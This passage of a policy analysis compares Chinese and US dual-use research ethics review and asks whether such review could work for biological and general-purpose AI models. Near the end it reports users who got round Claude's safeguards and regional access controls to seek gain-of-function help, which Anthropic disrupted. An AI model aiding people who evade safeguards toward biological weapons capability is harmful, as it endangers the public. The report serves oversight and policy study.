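China's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) took effect on 1 December 2023. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued them jointly with nine other bodies, including the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. The measures built on a 2021 law and 2022 policy guidance, which gave general direction but few practical rules, according to *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), a comment by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

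The measures cover research on people, including their personal data, research on laboratory animals, and other work that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An organisation that works in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, a term the measures do not define. This applies to companies as well as universities, whoever pays for the research. When the ministry published its draft, *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》* (顾, 尤 and 郑, 2023) noted that many Chinese AI companies had already begun to set up committees voluntarily.

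If a Chinese company wants to develop a language model that writes persuasive messages on public issues, the project leader first assesses the ethical risks using a method written by the company's committee. If the measures cover the project, the leader then submits the project plan, the safeguards, an emergency plan, the source of funding and plans for announcing the results.

The committee has at least seven members, including specialists in the field, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, and people from outside the company. For algorithms, members check fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability, along with data security and user protection. The committee normally decides within 30 days, and approval needs two-thirds of the members present. The project leader can appeal to the same committee.

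This project would also need what the English translation calls "expert reconsideration", because it belongs to one of seven categories on an official list:

- creating new species that could significantly affect human life and health, values or the environment;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and developing them further in the womb;
- basic research that alters the genetic material of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos;
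- clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness;
- developing human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, mental or emotional state, or health;
- developing algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

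After the company's committee approves the project, the provincial authority or the ministry responsible for the industry appoints a panel with at least five leading specialists in the field and experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the company's committee cannot take part. The panel examines whether the first review was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of its members must agree on the result. The company's committee then bases its final decision on the panel's opinion.

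The company has to register an approved project on a national platform within 30 days. Its committee must check progress at least every six months for projects on the list, and generally at least once a year for others. The committee can suspend or end the work. Anyone who starts without the required approval faces penalties under other Chinese laws, and possibly civil or criminal liability.

### Misuse or social effects

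The AI categories mainly concern the effects a system may have on its users and on society. The category that comes closest to addressing misuse covers any system with "the ability to mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness", whatever the developer or user intends. It could include a chatbot that persuades people to get vaccinated as well as one that spreads false rumours about vaccines. CSET, which published the English translation, summarises the category as covering models that can "manipulate" public opinion, a word that suggests a malicious user. The concern is at least partly political, since the criterion is influence over the public, not deception or harm.

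The category on autonomous systems is about safety. For example, a medical system that chooses treatments without a doctor could hurt a patient through an ordinary error, even if nobody misuses it. The category on human-machine systems similarly concerns the person using the system.

The measures do not mention misuse by third parties, the central concern of DURC. A committee could still consider it as a risk to life, health or public order, and the duty to plan for risks and emergencies gives it grounds to do so. But no item on the list would require an outside panel to review a model such as RFdiffusion. The closest item, creating new species, would apply only once somebody tried to make an organism.

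A group that generated viral genomes by computer and then built the viruses might therefore need expert reconsideration in China if officials considered the viruses new species with significant effects. In that case, China would separate computational from laboratory work at roughly the same point as the United States.

### Reactions in China and the 2025 draft

Published reactions have been mostly favourable. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), an article in a Chinese medical ethics journal, praises the measures for clarifying who is responsible and for introducing the list and the expert panels. 顾 and colleagues focus on what companies would have to do.

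The text still has weaknesses. It gives no test for when a model can "mobilize" opinion, so a strict official could apply the phrase to almost any popular chatbot. Companies may skip the second review if the same activity already needs state approval with ethics as a condition. The expert panel must also consider the needs of technology development and China's actual situation in science, which could encourage it to approve projects the government wants.

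Organisations must report to the national platform each year on their committees' work and on listed projects, but the measures do not require the government to publish the totals. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how often the committees reject projects. German KEFs have less power, but the Joint Committee's surveys at least show how little they are used.

Local governments can write more detailed rules, and some have extended their coverage of AI. *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, guidance from Chongqing's science and technology bureau (重庆市科学技术局, 2024), adds managing, developing, supplying and using AI to the activities that need review. A Chongqing developer may therefore have to go back to a review committee after finishing the research.

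In 2025 Chinese authorities drafted separate ethics measures for AI. It is uncertain whether they have since adopted them. The 2023 measures allow for such rules by giving priority to a ministry's special provisions for its own industry, if those provisions follow the spirit of the 2023 measures.

### The two systems compared

The five questions that any review scheme must answer show how differently the two countries approach AI.

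| Question | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | Possible misuse that could cause serious harm, in any discipline | Ethical risks to people, animals, the environment or society; a list for second review |
| Who identifies the work? | The researcher | The project leader, using the organisation's own method; the committee checks the list |
| Who reviews it? | A local committee or commissioner | A local committee, then a government-appointed panel for listed projects |
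| At what moment? | Before the project; sometimes again before publication | Before the project, then regular checks |
| What gives it force? | Mostly advice, with some funding conditions and state laws | A binding government rule with penalties, including for companies |

If universities in Germany and China each proposed to build RFdiffusion, the German definition would fit the project better, because a KEF could ask directly whether someone might use the model to design a toxin. But the researchers might never contact the KEF, and they could reject its advice. A Chinese committee could stop the project, but its members would have to think of that danger themselves. Neither system requires anyone to test the finished model for dangerous capabilities, the step most biosecurity organisations considered essential.

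## Does the life-sciences record support copying this review for AI?

Most of the AI proposals borrow from the US procedure, but the United States publishes much less about its reviews than Germany, whose Joint Committee publishes how many cases its committees report. The public evidence suggests that reviewers often change the projects they receive, and that the system is weakest at sending reviewers the right projects. Nobody can show that the system has prevented an attack. The case for copying it therefore depends heavily on whether the conditions that make review workable in biology also hold for AI, and they hold much better for some kinds of AI than for others.

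### The number of projects reviewed

The public cannot find out how many projects American committees have judged to be DURC. Federal agencies report these projects to the White House. HHS agencies did so in December 2024, listing the risks they had found and the safeguards in place, but they do not publish the reports. The closest public figure comes from *High Risk Research* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list. All of these had to be checked for DURC, but GAO did not say how many were judged to be DURC.

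The separate HHS review of enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, set up under the 2017 framework, is better documented because it handled few projects. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) counted three proposals up to September 2022, all on influenza. NIH first funded two of them in 2013, the government halted them in its 2014 pause, and they continued after the HHS group reviewed them in 2018. The group found the third proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. By July 2025 NIH had referred a fourth project, which received no funding.

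| Review | Period | Projects or papers | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC review of work supported by NIH | December 2017 to June 2024 | About 200 to 300 a year involved listed agents | Number judged to be DURC not public |
| HHS review of enhanced pathogens | 2017 to July 2025 | 4 | 3 changed, 1 not funded |
| Security review at ASM's journals | From the H5N1 dispute to April 2025 | No figure given | Some papers changed, none rejected on security grounds |
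| German ethics committees | 2016 to 2023 | At least 124 | Advice against 9 |

No project came through the HHS group's review unchanged, so the review was evidently more than a formality. But the group reviewed only four projects in about eight years, perhaps because such experiments are rare. Some applicants may also have changed their plans before the HHS group saw them, because a committee at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this work, lets applicants remove the risky element and avoid the departmental review. Those changes would count in the system's favour, but nobody has published a tally. Or funding agencies may have failed to refer projects that they should have.

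### The auditors' findings and the advisory board's verdict

GAO could not rule out that the HHS review had missed projects. It assessed the review on five features it looks for wherever a rare accident could have severe effects, as in nuclear safety: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and the authority to enforce decisions. It found shortcomings in the ability to perform reviews and in transparency.

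The HHS group could review only what a funding agency sent it, and agencies had to send research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. HHS had not explained how likely that had to be. One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as more likely than not and others as certain. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear, yet NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases. Every referral up to September 2022 came from NIAID, one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres. The group's recommendations did not bind the funding agency.

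HHS also kept the group's membership secret. Its chair said this protected the members, and officials described threats against staff whom people associated with gain-of-function research. This is a good reason to withhold names, but GAO thought HHS could still publish the members' qualifications. Without that information, the auditors could not judge whether the group had the right expertise.

HHS had not carried out these 2023 recommendations by December 2025. In January 2026, GAO said HHS should also publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the resulting safeguards and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. Officials at two HHS agencies, ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, favoured releasing general figures. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they did not publish such information because nobody required it. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed,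 but promised openness once a new policy was in place. The random audits and heavier penalties in the 2026 policy address the risk of missing projects.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reached a more favorable verdict in the same month as GAO's first audit. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), its working group found that the DURC policies "appear to have achieved their original intent", although they reached only a small fraction of life-sciences research. The group also thought the HHS review group had appropriate expertise. But the original intent was narrow, so institutions could examine every project on 15 agents correctly and still miss most of the research that might help an attacker. The board also had a stake in the verdict, since it helped write the definition of DURC.

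NSABB and GAO both wanted oversight to cover privately funded research, though agencies might need new powers from Congress to do it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023). NSABB had already recommended this wider oversight in 2016, but Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, told the board that the government had never acted on the recommendation.

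Many virologists thought that more review would do harm. In January 2023, 150 of them warned that cumbersome rules would constrain pandemic preparations and could leave people more vulnerable to future outbreaks (Zimmer and Mueller 2023). Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, told the board that new rules could interfere with tracking bird flu. Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University argued that the existing oversight worked, that the largest new viral threats come from nature, and that delays could hold up antiviral drugs.

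### The H5N1 papers and review by journals

The best-known case of dual-use review predates the DURC policies. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1 avian influenza. Each had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for human respiratory disease. NSABB initially recommended withholding details of the methods. A World Health Organization panel then supported full publication because of the work's value to public health, and the papers came out in 2012. Michael Imperiale, who was on the board during the review, told the National Academies workshop on in silico research that the journals, the two groups and NIH did not follow the board's first recommendation.

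People still disagree about whether the knowledge was worth the risk. According to some of the literature GAO reviewed, the papers identified the kinds of change that might let H5N1 spread more easily between people, which matters to officials watching the strain now in American dairy cattle. A 2023 article in *mBio* countered that the bird flu studies had not directly led to any approved vaccine or treatment. The eight experts GAO interviewed about gain-of-function research more generally split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

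The dispute is better evidence about the timing of review than about who was right. By the time the board saw the papers, the researchers had finished the experiments, and journals in more than one country could publish the results. The board could only advise. An outside panel that first hears of an AI model when its developers are ready to publish would be in much the same position.

After the dispute, ASM set up a Responsible Publications Committee for its journals. Papers that may contain DURC go through extra reviews and a discussion among experts from different fields. When Imperiale described the system in April 2025, ASM had asked authors for changes but had not rejected any paper over biosafety or biosecurity.

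This could mean that small edits were enough, that dangerous papers rarely reach the journals, or that the reviewers were lenient. Imperiale did not say how many papers the committee had examined, so the lack of rejections is weak evidence for any of these. He said most people who do this kind of review for journals do not really know what the concerns are, and he worried that an author turned away by one journal will try others. Two large preprint servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, also screen for dangerous material and pass the more worrying papers up for further review. Richard Sever, who works on them, said the servers needed more resources and a process for knowing what to worry about.

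Journals can also push in the opposite direction, as *Science* did when it asked for more detail in the paper on AI-redesigned proteins.

### How biosafety staff read the 2024 policy

Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, asked people who would have to apply the 2024 DURC policy for their views on it. They invited 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers from American universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories to a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024. Participants talked in 16 small-group sessions and two sessions of the whole group. The team recorded the discussions, identified recurring themes in more than 200,000 words of transcript, and sorted all the material into categories based on those themes.

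Most participants supported the policy's aims but doubted that they could apply it. One said that the people responsible for applying it "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants asked what probability counted as "likely" and what counted as "highly transmissible", a phrase that epidemiologists and biosafety officers may understand differently. They could not tell what a risk mitigation plan should contain. It might mean abandoning the project, using another organism or limiting what the researchers published. Nobody had said who would judge whether a plan was good enough. One participant had about 200 approved projects and did not know whether to review them all again.

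The policy's wording did not justify all of the confusion. One participant worried about having to review all the university's work that changes the host range of low-risk bacteria, although Category 1 covered only listed agents. Another complained about the word "directly", which OSTP had removed from the definition of DURC five months earlier. If specialists at a workshop on the policy misread it, a committee with less time probably would too.

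Participants also expected researchers to adapt, and one predicted that lead scientists would become "wordsmiths" who describe their work so that it falls outside the rules. Others thought the policy would create paperwork and reassure the public without making anyone safer. Some asked for a law with fines, because a funding condition doesn't cover organisations that take no federal money.

Gillum and colleagues chose participants through professional networks, so the 45 may not represent biosafety staff in general, and those who would have to do the extra work had a reason to dislike the policy. The workshop also took place seven months before the policy was due to take effect. The workshop is good evidence that the text was hard to use but much weaker evidence of how reviews would have turned out. But the same staff would have received the clause on computational research, which was vaguer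 than the parts they discussed.

### What nobody can learn from the record

Agencies cannot count the attacks that review prevents. None of the literature in GAO's 2026 audit identified an accident, illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. One of the eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible but not established. Leaving that dispute aside, one would expect no proven disaster if review worked, but also if attackers lacked the skill or interest to use published research, or if the danger had always been small.

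The burdens of review are nearly as hard to measure, and the 150 virologists were also making a prediction about them. The 2014 pause affected 21 projects that NIH could list, but no one has a list of the experiments that scientists never proposed because they expected trouble.

Some relevant evidence may be secret. A participant in Reno who had served on an intelligence panel said the risk was real but very difficult to explain outside a classified setting. This may be true, but other people cannot check it, and it does not help a committee make a decision.

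Researchers could test how consistently committees apply the definition of DURC by sending the same project descriptions to a dozen of them and comparing the decisions. Outsiders may also learn more from the minutes of biosafety committee meetings, which NIH has expected institutions to publish since June 2025. Safeguards are easier to test in AI, because evaluators can compare a model's results with and without them, while nobody can safely release a virus to find out whether a risk mitigation plan worked.

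### Whether a proposal reveals the danger

In a grant proposal, a virologist names the organism and describes what she hopes to do to it. NIH could count its 200 to 300 projects a year because the list of agents made them easy to find. Predicting what an experiment will produce has been much harder. One participant in Reno pointed out that scientists often have to do an experiment and repeat it before they know whether it has produced anything worrying.

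The most useful information in a research proposal for a biological AI model is probably the training data. A plan to train on measurements of how human viruses escape immunity is a clear warning, and a reviewer could spot it before anyone had spent money on computing. A plan for a general protein design tool like RFdiffusion has no comparable warning sign, and another group can add virus data later. A committee could still stop a few obviously risky projects. The counterargument is that developers who describe such plans openly are the ones most likely to take care anyway.

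A company planning a general-purpose model can tell a reviewer the model's size, its training data and roughly what the company expects it to do, but this would not show whether the model will be able to help with virology. Developers can estimate a model's abilities from earlier models, as NIST suggested in its draft guidance. This should work when progress is gradual but will fail for abilities that appear unexpectedly, so a review at the proposal stage cannot replace tests of the finished model.

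### Whether funders can enforce the rules

A funding condition works best where researchers need public money and have few alternatives, as in much of university virology. In biology, it already fails outside universities, which is why NSABB and GAO both wanted to extend oversight to private work. The select agent rules, by contrast, cover companies as well as grant holders, because Congress made them law and tied the duties to possession of a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

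Funders could require review of many of the small biological AI models that academics publish openly, which fell below the computing thresholds in the 2023 executive order. They could not require it for similar models that companies build with investors' money, so critics can object, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis did for language models, that the burden would fall on academics.

Federal funding conditions, which DURC review relies on, give agencies little control over general-purpose models. Agencies can set rules for the scientists who use them, because a federally funded virologist who plans an experiment with a chatbot is still doing a regulated experiment. But those rules cover only her project, and the model remains available to everyone else. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes growing calls for the US government to review new AI models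 itself, in place of voluntary consultations between companies and officials. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. The government could require such reviews only with legal authority over companies, which DURC review has never had.

### Whether qualified reviewers exist

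The life sciences have experienced reviewers, but the accounts from GAO, Imperiale and the staff in Reno give less reason for confidence than people who cite the precedent tend to assume.

To review a biological AI model, a committee would need experts in pathogens and experts in machine learning. Such people are hard to find even for a rich organisation. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative told the National Academies workshop that his organisation was new to the field, had found it difficult to get the right resources, and had brought in outside experts to write a risk framework covering all its biological models. Most universities could not do the same, although they might send difficult cases to a shared national panel.

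Most experts on general-purpose models work for the companies that build them. These staff can test a model more thoroughly than a visiting committee could, and some companies employ biologists. But the staff are judging their own employer's product, so they lack the independence that GAO looks for in any body that oversees something dangerous. Government testers are more independent, but they depend on companies for access. The shortage of reviewers looks easier to fix than this dependence, because a government can pay people to learn.

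### Whether a laboratory still stands in the way

Someone who wants to misuse a virology paper must still obtain the organism and work with it, and a government can monitor parts of that process. According to the Congressional Research Service, 187 US organisations with biosafety level 3 laboratories and eight with level 4, the highest, had registered under the select agent rules in 2022, and inspectors can visit that many.

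This condition carries over well to biological AI models, because somebody still has to make and test what they design. That also supports the common argument for screening DNA orders instead of reviewing models. The strongest objection is that some AI designs have already got past screening software, so the choice between screening and review depends on how quickly suppliers can improve that software.

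General-purpose models cast doubt on this condition because they can help with the laboratory stage. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts. According to Bettelheim and Owens, 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two or three years. The experts thought the chief threat was that AI would make such work possible for less skilled people and states. The survey records opinions and doesn't measure what anyone has managed to do. If the experts are right, a rule that depends on laboratory work being difficult will become less reliable as the models improve.

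Other harms, such as the disinformation and cyberattacks in Grinbaum and Adomaitis's rewritten criteria, involve no laboratory, and DURC review offers little guidance on them.

### Whether anyone can delay publication

A journal can hold back a paper while people debate it, as happened with H5N1, but another journal may publish it. NSABB thought this was less of a problem than it seems. It found that most researchers could communicate DURC responsibly if somebody identified it early and thought carefully about when, where and how to publish.

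Developers of biological AI models often post the weights online before a journal has made any decision. Patangay also pointed out that computational work is easier to move than laboratory work, so a group that dislikes one country's rules can set up in another. The websites that host data and models may be better placed to intervene than journals. Staff at Dryad, a research data repository, check every submission for sensitive or private data and refer authors to repositories with tighter access when Dryad decides not to publish. Hosts could check for biological hazards in the same way if they had usable criteria, though a developer could still choose a host that does not check.

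Companies that keep a general-purpose model on their own servers have far more control over it than a journal has over a paper. They can postpone a release, refuse certain questions and withdraw access later. Anthropic's most recent models, for example, restrict biological queries whose answers people could misuse. In this one respect, a commercial chatbot suits life-sciences review better than a protein design model whose makers publish the weights. However, the company decides how long to delay a release, and it loses customers during the delay.

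### When the AI company sees the work first

In September 2026 Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of such control in practice. It described five cases, found between December and August, in which people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. The users had got round Anthropic's safeguards, including some meant to block people in certain regions, and Anthropic said it had disrupted all five cases.

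The cases can be read in two ways. Anthropic called them evidence of significant dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". The Congressional Research Service stressed to Congress that Anthropic had not accused these working scientists of intending harm. On Anthropic's account, it may have caught the early stages of something dangerous. A sceptic could say that it had interrupted research of a kind that the United States funded for years, and that the users' institutions may have approved. Anthropic did not claim that Claude was about to cause a biological attack, and it admitted that intent is hard to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives.

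DURC review mostly avoids the question of intent, because a committee can put conditions on a project even when it completely trusts the scientist. An AI company has to decide whether the user is a legitimate scientist, and it may know little more about the user than their account, location and questions.

Anthropic sees things that no funder sees, because it receives requests as the work happens, from people in many countries and whatever their funding. A funder reads a proposal and then a progress report. American research policy would not have applied to a foreign scientist with no American funding, so Anthropic may have been the only American organisation in a position to notice such a scientist's work.

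An AI company sees only part of a research project. It cannot inspect the laboratory, and it may not know whether a committee has already weighed the benefits against the risks. A DURC committee can suggest a safer organism or a change to the publication plan, whereas a company can refuse to answer or close the account. Scientists it blocks by mistake have no right of appeal like the one the 2014 policy gave researchers within their universities. Measured against GAO's five features, a company like Anthropic has the technical expertise and the power to enforce its decisions, but it lacks independence because it is policing its own paying customers. Outsiders know about these five cases only because the company chose to publish them.

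Anthropic concluded that protecting this kind of help would require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", along with enough stored data to identify misuse. University review committees could supply one of those signals. A virologist could show the AI company her committee's approval of a project. The company would then answer questions within the project's limits and alert the committee if her requests went beyond them. This would combine the committee's knowledge of the project with the company's view of her daily work for the first time.

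This might work at an American university. It would work badly for scientists in a country that the company distrusts, because the company would have little reason to believe their committee. It would not work at all for models that people have downloaded. Many scientists would also object to sharing unpublished ideas with a company that stores them. And if the committee approved an experiment that the company refused to help with, the funding agency, which would settle a DURC dispute, would have no authority over the company.
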